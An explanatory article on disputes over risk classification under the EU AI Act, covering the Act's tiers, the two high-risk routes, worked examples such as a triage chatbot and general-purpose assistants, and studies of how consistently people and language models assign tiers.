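# Disputes over risk categories in tiered AI regulation

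## How tiered AI rules sort systems and what the sorting decides

Tiered AI regulation sorts AI systems into categories, or tiers, by the risk they pose, and a company's duties for its system depend heavily on the tier. The largest example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and which the EU's legislators amended in July 2026. The Act bans some uses of AI. For others it requires testing and documentation, or just telling people that AI is being used, and it places almost no duties on most AI software.

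The case for tiers starts from how uneven the risks are. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, assumes that most AI systems pose little or no risk while a few can do harm that is hard to detect. A rejected job applicant, for instance, often cannot find out why software ranked them low, and so cannot tell whether it treated them unfairly. A single set of rules for all AI would be too strict for a spam filter or too lenient for software that helps decide who gets a loan. Examining every system separately would take more staff and time than any authority has. With tiers, legislators estimate the risk once for a whole class of systems, and each company then only has to work out which class its system is in.

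The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Both vary by degree, but a system is either in a tier or out of it, so two recruitment tools that differ slightly can be subject to very different requirements. For the most part, nobody measures the risk of an individual system. The Commission weighs risk earlier, when it considers adding a new use to the high-risk list. Under Article 7, it must consider how autonomously such systems act, whether a person can override them, how far people depend on the outcome and how easily the damage can be reversed. A company classifying its own product mostly uses the product's type and purpose as proxies for risk.

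### The tiers and their dates

The top tier contains nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply to practices more than to technologies. For example, software that infers emotions is illegal in offices and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, which are lawful.

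High-risk AI systems are the most heavily regulated of those the law allows. Systems in the next tier down, such as chatbots and generators of synthetic images, are subject to transparency duties. The remaining systems have no tier-specific duties, though Article 4 still requires all providers and professional users of AI to take some steps to help their staff understand AI.

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from AI systems. These models can do many different tasks competently and be built into many different products; the large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. A model is a component, and a system is the product built around it that people use. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted only systems. Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, added the chapter on models during the negotiations. According to the European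 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. The most capable models fall into a stricter systemic-risk tier.

| Category | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring | No sale or use for that practice | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the newest ban |
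| High-risk: listed uses | CV sorting | High-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk: regulated products | AI in robot-assisted surgery | High-risk duties, or product law in their place | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots | Disclosure | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for some content generators already on sale |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none | – |
| General-purpose AI models | Large language models | Separate duties for the model's provider | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

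The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both high-risk dates, which the Act had originally set at 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. One reason was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment procedures that the Act relies on. The high-risk duties have therefore not yet bound anyone, and arguments about who owes them have not been tested in practice.

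### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the AI Act contains two tests, and meeting either one is enough to classify a system as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording of both.

The product route, in Article 6(1), sets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that product must need a safety assessment by an outside body before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health or safety, such as radio interference, no longer qualifies either.

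The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), classifies an AI system by what people will use it for, regardless of the kind of product it is in. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Typical entries are scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating borrowers' creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people can never use this exemption.

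Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the law defines as the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents.

### Who classifies and who checks

When a software company sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider, because it developed the system (or had someone develop it) and markets it under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, because it uses the system professionally. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, warns that a deployer, importer or distributor that modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties.

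The provider classifies its system first. If the software company decides that its tool is not high-risk, even though recruitment is on the list, it doesn't need anyone's approval in advance. But it must write down its reasoning before the tool goes on sale, register the tool in an EU database, and hand over the reasoning if a national authority asks for it.

Two other bodies can become involved later. A notified body is an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products before sale, and it has a role only for some high-risk systems. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks systems already on the market. If it disagrees with the provider, it can move the system into the high-risk tier and impose penalties for the mistake.

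### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, including risks from foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. Before selling the system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) identifies technical documentation and human oversight as core obligations. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before the sale, demonstrating, in some cases to a notified body, that the system meets these requirements.

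*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, from 2 December 2027, certain deployers of listed-use systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. The expense of these duties, and the fines for breaching them, give companies a reason to care how their systems are classified.

Two high-risk systems can still face quite different obligations. For products under Section B of Annex I, which covers aircraft, cars and trains among others, almost none of the AI Act's high-risk provisions apply directly, and the rules have to come through the law for each sector. For products under Section A, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already protects people at least as well, so that providers do not have to meet the matching duty in the Act.

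### Tiers that exclude and duties that add up

The Commission draws the Act as a pyramid with four layers, which wrongly implies that every system belongs in exactly one. The transparency duties apply in addition to any other requirements for a system. Some categories do exclude one another. A system cannot be both high-risk and not high-risk for the same use, and documentation cannot make a prohibited practice lawful.

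A bank's chatbot that also rates loan applicants is subject to two sets of duties. It is high-risk because credit scoring is a listed use, and customers are also entitled to know that they are dealing with a machine. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that the delay left the chatbot duty in place from August 2026. The disclosure duty therefore already applies, and the high-risk duties will apply sixteen months later. Similarly, a company that trains a general-purpose model and builds a recruitment product on it has obligations for both the model and the product.

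Two lawyers who argue over whether the bank's system is "a transparency case" or "a high-risk case" may both be right, because a system can be both. Only one can be right if they disagree about whether it is high-risk at all.

### Kinds of legal text, and the unfinished guidelines

How a system is classified can depend on several kinds of text with different legal weight. Articles contain the binding rules. Annexes are also binding and contain the long lists that the articles refer to. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, give the legislators' reasons and are not themselves rules. Delegated acts are binding measures that the Commission adopts under powers the legislators gave it, subject to objection by Parliament or the Council. Through these acts, the Commission can add uses to Annex III, remove them, or change the four conditions for the exemption, so the boundary of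 the high-risk tier can move without a new law.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are only the Commission's reading of the law and are not binding, and they leave authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Skadden still expects them to influence how regulators interpret and enforce the Act. They are also the only official text that works through examples of both systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

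Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to issue these guidelines. It published a draft on 19 May, after "various delays" (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, 2026), and took comments until 23 July. The text was still a draft in late November. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026), however, reports that there is no formal timeline and that the Commission plans to finish before the high-risk rules take effect.

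The looser account seems safer. The Commission has said it will consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, before it adopts the guidelines. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), which reports on the Board's 18 November session, does not include the guidelines among its topics, and the next session is due in early March. The Commission could still adopt them in December if it consults the Board some other way.

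One important part of the draft is also dated. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* notes that the draft advises providers to use only the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14) and ignore those in other product laws. Legislators rewrote Article 3(14) seven weeks after the draft came out.

### What a classification dispute is

A classification dispute is a disagreement over which tier a system or model belongs in. The parties may be a provider and a market surveillance authority, a provider and its customer, or two lawyers in the same company. These disputes have three sources: unclear wording in the rules, unclear facts about the system, and parties choosing the tier that suits their interests.

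Unclear words are the easiest to document, because the legislators have admitted to some. In Recital 7 of the Omnibus, they concede that the old definition of "safety component" was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems met it. The Act's list of definitions also omits "narrow procedural task" and "preparatory task", although the exemption depends on both. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) finds that the draft guidelines interpret the product route more broadly than businesses may have assumed, and the exemption in the same article more narrowly than many providers anticipate.

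People can also agree on what a rule means but disagree about the facts of a particular system. For example, they may all accept that a CV-sorting tool escapes the high-risk tier only if it does not materially influence who gets hired. But the provider may not know whether recruiters in a particular office ever open the applications the tool ranks at the bottom. Engineers may also disagree about whether a failure in a machine's control software would endanger anyone.

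The provider classifies its system first and pays the costs that follow, so it has a financial interest in the choice. It writes the instructions and sales material that fix the intended purpose, and recital 7 describes a system's safety function as a purpose "determined by the provider". Without being dishonest, a provider can choose the cheaper of two defensible readings, or reword its instructions until the cheaper one fits. The legislators have limited this freedom in places. For example, the new ban on intimate images covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, whatever purpose the provider had in mind. For most listed uses, classification still depends heavily on the provider's own description.

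A single dispute can have all three sources, and fixing one may not fix the others. For example, a more precise definition of "preparatory task" would not show whether recruiters read the low-ranked applications, and a provider that knew whether they did would still have a reason to prefer the lighter tier.

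## How one system comes to fit several categories

The AI Act sorts a system mainly by its intended purpose, as stated in the provider's own documents, including sales material. Under Article 3(12), that purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use". Several rules apply to the same description, and falling under one rarely exempts a system from the others, so a single product can end up in two or three categories.

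### From the description to a tier

Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out general principles for reading the provider's description. Paragraph 10 distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition is a use outside that purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse in their risk management, but it does not determine a system's tier. If visitors with chest pain sometimes type their symptoms into a hospital's parking-and-directions chatbot, that alone does not make the chatbot a triage system. In paragraph 11, the Commission asks providers to describe what the system does and every context in which they intend it to be used, so that its scope is clear.

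With that description in hand, the provider works through a series of checks. The Act prescribes no order, but this one follows its structure:

1. Is the product an AI system? Under Article 3(1), it must infer from its input how to generate its output. A form that adds up points on a scale that nurses wrote probably does not.
2. Does Article 5 ban the use? If so, the analysis ends there.
3. Does the system meet both conditions of the product route, a link to an Annex I safety law and a required outside assessment? If so, it is high-risk on that route.
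4. Does Annex III list the use? If so, the system is high-risk on the listed-use route, unless the Article 6(3) exemption applies.
5. Do people interact with the system directly, or does it generate synthetic content? If so, it has disclosure duties under Article 50, whatever the earlier answers were.

The product check and the Annex III check are independent. Article 6(2) makes listed systems high-risk "in addition to" those on the product route, so a provider that passes one check still has to run the other. A system with several purposes qualifies as high-risk if any one of them is listed in Annex III.

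Under paragraph 13, a provider unsure how to classify its system can ask the market surveillance authorities or the Commission's AI Act service desk. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so it can classify the system correctly and later find that customers use it for something else.

### A chatbot that triages emergency patients

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a chatbot for the emergency department. Patients type their symptoms on a tablet in the waiting room. The chatbot asks a few more questions and gives each patient an urgency level. A nurse calls patients in order of urgency but can change the order.

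The company might first check whether the chatbot counts as medical software. EU law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, so the answer also depends on the company's own description. A brochure that advertises the chatbot's ability to recognise likely strokes and heart attacks describes something very close to diagnosis. The chatbot would then be a regulated product in its own right by the European Commission's criteria, because the company sells it independently, with its own intended purpose, and product law covers it directly. The Omnibus's narrower definition of "safety component" doesn't help the company, since it applies only to components. The chatbot is high-risk on the product route if it also needs an outside assessment, which depends on its risk class under medical device law.

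Emergency triage falls under point 5(d) of Annex III, which covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, or that dispatch or prioritise emergency services, "as well as of emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Read literally, the last phrase refers to dispatching triage systems, which makes no sense, and the European Commission's list of covered systems has the same problem. The Commission's examples make the meaning clearer. They include software that prioritises patients in emergency departments and a chatbot that judges how severe and urgent a mental health crisis is. Both are high-risk even if a nurse makes the final decision, because in the Commission's view human involvement does not affect whether a use is in Annex III, though it can affect whether the exemption applies.

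Each triage example specifies that the system does not perform clinical assessment or diagnosis. The Commission needs this qualification to separate these systems from medical devices, but it is hard to apply. A chatbot that decides from a patient's answers that chest pain is more urgent than a sprained ankle seems to be making a clinical assessment, if a crude one. The company could describe the same software as "recognising signs of cardiac emergencies" or as "ordering the queue by patients' answers", and each description favours a different regulatory route. A regulator who examined the software's computations might find no difference between the two.

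Finally, the product is a chatbot, so patients have to be told that they are dealing with a machine. This duty applies on top of either high-risk classification.

| How the chatbot is read | Duties apply from | Article 6(3) exemption | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | Not available | Notified body, under medical device law |
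| Emergency triage, point 5(d) | 2 December 2027 | Available in principle | By the provider itself |
| Chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Not relevant | None |

In December 2026, the company has only the disclosure duty and the general duty on AI literacy. Its later duties will depend on the route. Of the two high-risk routes, the product route gives the company eight more months but requires it to satisfy a notified body, while the listed-use route lets it assess itself.

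The date the high-risk rules start to apply also affects which systems are exempt. Under Article 111(2), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the rules cover a system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) A chatbot first put on sale to private hospitals in March 2028 would miss this exemption on the listed-use route, because the rules for that route would already apply. On the product route, it could stay exempt until its design changed significantly.

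The exemption helps this company less than the table suggests. It excludes systems that profile people, and the Commission counts evaluating someone's health from their personal data as a typical case of profiling, so a chatbot that ranks patients by their symptoms would almost certainly not qualify. The difference between the routes matters more for simpler tools. One of the Commission's examples is a display that shows the commander at an accident site the casualties' locations and body temperatures, without ranking them. The Commission considers this a listed use but exempts it. If the same display were a medical device that needed outside assessment, it would be high-risk with no exemption.

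A chatbot may also qualify as high-risk by both routes, and the law only partly settles what happens then. The legislators added a rule to Article 43(3) that such a system follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and recital 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) presents this as a clarification. So the company goes through the medical device procedure and doesn't need a separate one for Annex III. But Article 113 sets different starting dates for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) and Article 6(2), and this chatbot is high-risk under both. In its draft, the Commission applies Article 6(2) to emergency systems only where Article 6(1) does not apply, which suggests a date of August 2028. The words "in addition to" in Article 6(2) suggest December 2027. The Commission's reading is more workable, because under the alternative some medical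 devices would need an assessment of their AI eight months before the same requirements applied to the rest. But a company that plans around the later date is taking a risk, because that reading is still only in a draft.

Small differences in function can matter as much as the route. The Commission treats software as high-risk if it listens to emergency calls for keywords suggesting a medical emergency and helps the call-taker judge how severe the case is. It considers software that transcribes a panicked caller's words and picks out relevant keywords to be outside point 5(d), because that software does not evaluate or classify the call. Since both products spot keywords for the call-taker, the boundary depends on whether picking out "not breathing" already amounts to classifying the call, and careful people could disagree about that.

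### Emotion recognition

If the company adds a voice mode to its triage chatbot and trains it to detect panic in users' voices, the chatbot becomes an emotion recognition system. Article 3(39) defines this as a system that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The text version was outside this category because typed messages are not biometric data. Emotion recognition is a listed use under Annex III point 1(c).

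Classification also depends on what the feature detects. Under recital 18 of the Act, physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. A chatbot that detects pain in a patient's voice is therefore not an emotion recognition system, but one that detects panic probably is, although a patient may express both at once. To stop providers from avoiding the category by relabelling emotions, the Commission treats software that uses biometric data to find that someone has an angry "attitude" as emotion recognition. A broadcaster that tracks how often its newsreaders smile is not recognising emotions, so long as it draws no conclusion about how they feel.

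The voice feature could also change who assesses the chatbot on the listed-use route. In most areas of Annex III, providers assess their own systems, but for biometric systems Article 43(1) allows this only if the provider has applied official European standards or, failing those, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body, which is an outside assessor, has to be involved. Most of the standards are still unwritten, so a company that adds panic detection may need a notified body.

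The same emotion-recognition software can be high-risk or banned under the AI Act, depending on whose emotions it infers. Article 5(1)(f) bans software that infers emotions at work and in education. The Commission lists software that judges call-centre customers' satisfaction from their voices as a high-risk use, so the Act itself does not ban it, although other laws, such as data protection law, still might. If the employer uses the same software on the same recordings to see which of its agents sound bored, it infers emotions at work and breaks the ban.

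The exception for medical and safety reasons moves a system from the banned tier into the high-risk one. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain this as a balancing decision. They argue that the interference with workers' rights remains excessive, but that a purpose such as protecting people from physical harm is important enough to justify it. (They use the word "security" where the Act uses "safety".) If they are right, the two tiers do not measure how intrusive the software is. A camera that analyses crane operators' faces is just as intrusive whether the employer wants to prevent accidents or to identify workers who dislike a new shift pattern.

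This explanation makes sense of the rule, but it also shows why people will argue about the exception. The provider states the system's purpose, and almost any monitoring of workers can be described as a safety measure. The stakes are unusually high until December 2027, because the ban already applies but the high-risk duties do not. Until then, a system outside the exception is illegal, while for one within it the main duty under the Act is to tell the people exposed to it. The ban covers use as well as sale, which is a check on abuse that the ordinary high-risk classification lacks. An employer that buys a "safety" system and then consults its emotion scores in performance reviews breaks the ban itself, however the provider describes the system.

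The ban probably does not prohibit the triage chatbot. Read literally, it could extend to patients, because an emergency department is a workplace and the ban refers to "a natural person" without mentioning employees. The medical exception would cover the chatbot's use with patients, but not a hospital's use of the same voice feature to identify triage nurses who were losing patience with the public.

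### Assistants sold for any purpose

The provider of a general-purpose AI system often has no definite use in mind. Article 3(66) of the EU AI Act defines such a system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. For example, an assistant that drafts emails, summarises reports and writes code can also rank job applicants if someone pastes in their CVs.

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider does not consistently limit such a system's use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including those uses, and the system as high-risk. This applies "in particular" where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's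 other material promotes them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and the same across all the materials.

Suppose a software company sells an assistant to employers. If its website shows a personnel manager asking the assistant for a shortlist of candidates, the assistant is high-risk even if the terms of service forbid use in recruitment, because the company promotes a listed use and excludes it only in its terms. If the company advertises the assistant "for every team and every task" and never mentions recruitment, the assistant is still high-risk under paragraph 12, since ranking CVs is an obvious thing for an employer to try. If the company sells it for drafting and research, and its advertisements, instructions and contracts all forbid customers to use it to assess applicants or staff, the assistant stays out of the high-risk tier, at least for employment. The company would also have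 to deal with other listed uses its customers might foreseeably attempt, such as marking trainees' exams.

Providers can object that nearly every assistant on the market is broadly capable and advertised as such. If silence about high-risk uses counts as intending them, most assistants are high-risk by default, for many listed uses at once, and their providers would have to test for each one. They can also point to the law's text. Article 3(12) refers to the use "specified" in the provider's information, and a capability that nobody mentions is hard to call specified. When legislators wanted foreseeable results to count regardless of purpose, they wrote that into the law, as they did in the new ban on intimate images. Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that have "not been classified as high-risk", so legislators evidently expected some to be outside the tier.

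The reply is that the provider can avoid this result by deciding what it is selling and stating it consistently. Without such a rule, providers would benefit from being vague. A company could avoid all the high-risk duties that apply to a "CV-sorting tool" by selling the same ability as part of an assistant that "does anything". Article 3(12) also counts promotional material as evidence of the intended purpose, so a provider cannot expect its legal exclusions to outweigh its advertisements.

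This reply works better against a provider that merely excludes a use than against one that doesn't mention it. A provider whose own demonstration shows the assistant picking a shortlist has specified that use in its sales material, so the Act alone supports the result. When the provider is silent, the Commission uses foreseeability to extend the intended purpose, two paragraphs after placing foreseeable misuse outside that purpose. The Commission could answer that a use the provider has never ruled out isn't misuse, but a court might still find that the draft guidelines go further than the Act.

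Even if paragraph 12 survives unchanged, it probably won't make most assistants high-risk. Providers are more likely to add lists of forbidden uses to their instructions and advertisements, which is much cheaper than a conformity assessment. Paragraph 12 covers how the provider describes the limits, and does not require the assistant to refuse a request to rank CVs. An assistant with well-drafted exclusions could therefore leave the high-risk tier and still rank CVs, and responsibility would then pass to the employer that asked it to.

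### When the customer changes the purpose

Article 25, which the Commission summarises in paragraph 14, sets out how that responsibility passes. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer or anyone else who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that the seller consistently describes as a tool for booking appointments, a use the Commission puts outside point 5(d). The emergency department later writes new instructions for the chatbot so that it asks arriving patients about their symptoms and ranks the patients by urgency. By giving the chatbot a listed use, the hospital has become the provider of a high-risk system. It now has all the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, for software it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

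The original seller stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help the hospital. Article 25(2) obliges it to hand over enough technical documentation for the hospital to comply, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. However, a seller that has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one has no duty to cooperate or hand over the documentation. Such an exclusion also helps to keep the seller's system out of the high-risk tier. If the hospital ignored the exclusion, it could have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to meet them. It might then have to abandon the new use, which may be what the legislators wanted.

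It is less clear what counts as modifying the purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's documents, which a customer cannot rewrite, so Article 25 must mean that the customer sets its own purpose for the system. A department that writes standing instructions and applies them to every patient has surely done so. A recruiter who once pastes ten CVs into the office assistant and asks for the best three is a harder case. That could be a change of purpose, or just misuse of a system whose purpose stays the same. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 to explain when each of its conditions applies.

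Paragraph 12 and Article 25(1)(c) can also both apply to the same cases. If the seller had described its chatbot vaguely, as a tool for "all patient communication", the Commission's approach would make it high-risk from the day it went on sale. The seller would be the provider, and the hospital only a deployer. With the narrow description, the hospital is the provider. Suppose neither has done the conformity assessment, and a patient comes to harm after the chatbot puts them too far down the queue. Each then has a reason to blame the other, and which of them was responsible for the assessment may depend on a few lines of sales material.

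## How often classifiers disagree

No disputes have been decided yet, so the evidence comes from researchers who sorted AI systems into risk tiers themselves or watched other people do it. Most counted how many systems fell into each tier, and only a few checked whether two people would put the same system in the same tier.

### A quarter of German AI startups

The largest count since the Act became law is *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), by the non-profit appliedAI Institute for Europe. The institute examined 628 German AI startups, which had 2,451 uses of AI between them. It could not place 69 of the startups in any tier. Of the other 559, it classified 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as having only transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk. It found no prohibited systems.

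The institute compares its 25.4% with the Commission's 2021 estimate, made in its impact assessment, that "only 5% to 15%" of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the estimate does not hold for German startups. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, had already criticized the estimate in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, asking for a substitute assessment and pointing to the Act's "expansive definition" of high-risk systems.

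But the two figures count different things. The Commission estimated the share of applications that are high-risk, while the institute counted startups and gave each one the tier of its riskiest product. A company with three harmless tools and one CV-sorter therefore counts as a high-risk startup. The average startup had about four uses of AI. If each use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, which is well inside the Commission's range, about a quarter of startups would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). The real share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, since a company with one medical product is likely to have others, but the institute's headline figures don't include it.

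The 25.4% may also be too high for startups. The institute ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which could take some listed systems out of the tier, because guidance on it was lacking. The Digital Omnibus, which became law after the institute had finished, also narrowed the definition of "safety component", while the institute had expected it to change only the dates. The startups' products are not a random sample of AI software in use, because the startups either applied to join the institute's list or were nominated by its partners, mainly venture capital firms.

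### Five models and two reviewers

To classify so many products, the institute had an OpenAI model search the web and describe each startup's uses of AI. Five language models (ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinker and Mistral Large) then each chose a tier based on the description and instructions written by the institute's lawyers and AI experts. The institute assigned the tier chosen most often. If tiers tied, for example with two votes each, it assigned the lower one.

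Two reviewers then checked the models' label and kept it if both accepted it. Otherwise, they discussed the case and picked the class they found "most reasonable".

| Label after review | Models chose high-risk | Models chose transparency | Models chose low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

Reviewers kept the models' label for 501 of the 559 startups, which the institute reports as 89.6% accuracy. "Accuracy" is too strong a term, because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, and people tend to stay close to a suggested answer. Reviewers who had not seen it might have agreed with the models less often.

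The 89.6% figure is also higher because the calculation leaves out the 69 startups that nobody could classify, which were presumably among the hardest. Counting all of them as failures would lower it to 79.8%, but that would be too harsh, because the models were allowed to answer "uncertain" and may often have been right to.

In 57 of the 58 cases that the reviewers changed, the models had chosen a stricter tier than the reviewers did, even though the rule for ties favoured the lower tier. The models classified 197 startups as high-risk, and the reviewers reduced that to 142. Without the review, the reported high-risk share would have been 35%.

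The reviewers overturned 55 of the 197 high-risk labels but only one of the 220 low-risk labels. The models may almost never miss a high-risk system, or the reviewers may have checked high-risk labels more closely than low-risk ones. A second pair of reviewers, classifying even fifty startups without seeing the labels, could have helped settle this. The institute also doesn't report how often its two reviewers disagreed with each other, which would have been more useful here than the accuracy figure.

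### Counts based on the draft law

*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (Liebl and Klein, 2023), an earlier appliedAI study, used drafts of the law, which was still being negotiated, to classify 106 systems for ordinary company departments such as marketing and purchasing. It put 19 systems (18%) in the high-risk tier and 44 (42%) in the low-risk tier, classed one as possibly prohibited, and left 42 (40%) as unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%.

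Liebl and Klein counted systems, so their 18% is easier to compare with the Commission's estimate than the startup figure is. It is only slightly above the top of the Commission's range. But their examples came from a public library of AI uses, and they say the examples were chosen at random and serve only as illustrations.

Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, applied the Commission's 2021 draft to a list of German AI products and projects. They found that the Act would regulate only about 30% of them and that the rest would be low-risk. The most comparable figure in the 2026 study is the 52% of startups with either high-risk or transparency duties. Hauer and colleagues warn that their list was not representative. They also often found it unclear whether a provision applied to a given system.

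The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in the 2023 appliedAI study to 11% in the 2026 one. The drop may be due more to method than to clearer rules in the final text of the law. The later reviewers settled their disagreements by choosing the most reasonable class, while Liebl and Klein left doubtful cases open. The two studies also used different samples.

### Practitioners and a language model

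Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They built an online questionnaire that takes the user through the Act's tests. They watched 11 people use it to classify a system from their own work, then had 67 others use it alone.

Several participants misread the question about banned practices. They considered how someone might misuse the system instead of its intended purpose, and often chose the wrong tier as a result. Participants also struggled with "safety component", which the Act defined differently from some of the product laws it refers to. When unsure, some may have picked an answer and carried on. Ten of the 11 participants completed a follow-up survey, and five of them felt confident about classifying a system with the tool.

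Among the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether product law requires an outside assessment. Only six opened the contact details for an expert. Schnitzer and colleagues give no error rate, and because participants brought their own systems, the study could not test whether two people would classify the same system the same way.

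*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model instead. The researchers had another model write 339 short scenarios, each for a specified tier, such as prohibited or high-risk, and treated that tier as the correct answer. They then gave a small Mistral model access to the Act's text and asked it to classify each scenario. It correctly identified 89% of the prohibited scenarios and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the 99 minimal-risk ones. It put the other 70 or so in too strict a tier, the same direction of error as in the German study.

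Some of those errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Davvetas and colleagues define their "limited-risk" tier partly by Article 10, although that article sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also concede that one scenario they label high-risk, about manipulating social media to influence voters, could count as prohibited. There is little to check their results against. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) lists three benchmarks specific to the AI Act and describes only the Davvetas benchmark as covering risk classification. The models that chose the tiers in both studies are also far behind the best models of late 2026, so these error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

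### What an agreement statistic adds

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to have two people classify the same systems separately and report the percentage on which they match. But when one tier is rare, that percentage can overstate how well they agree.

Suppose two lawyers each sort 100 systems, and each calls 20 of them high-risk. They agree on 10 high-risk systems and on 70 that are not high-risk, so they match on 80%. Two people who handed out the same labels at random, in the same proportions, would match 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

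κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on analysing US court decisions, reproduces the usual scale, on which 0.375 is only "fair" agreement and "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. The low score is consistent with how the lawyers applied the high-risk label, which is what matters to a company. At least one lawyer called 30 of the systems high-risk, and the lawyers agreed on only 10 of those.

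Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups. Only one of the classification studies, *Tough Decisions?* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), reports such a statistic for AI Act tiers. In that study, 16 people, seven with a legal background, classified eight systems under the 2021 draft. Four systems were examples from the draft and four were cases other researchers had called difficult. Each person classified half the systems unaided and half with a decision tree, a series of questions leading to a tier.

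Without the decision tree, participants reached an alpha of 0.32 on the easy cases and 0.23 on the hard ones. The tree raised agreement on the easy cases to 0.44 but lowered it on the hard ones to 0.09, which is close to chance. Even the legal group reached only 0.51 on the easy cases without the tree. Accuracy, which Hanif and colleagues measured only on the easy cases, rose from 65.6% to 71.9% with the tree, a gain of only two correct answers, from 21 to 23 out of 32.

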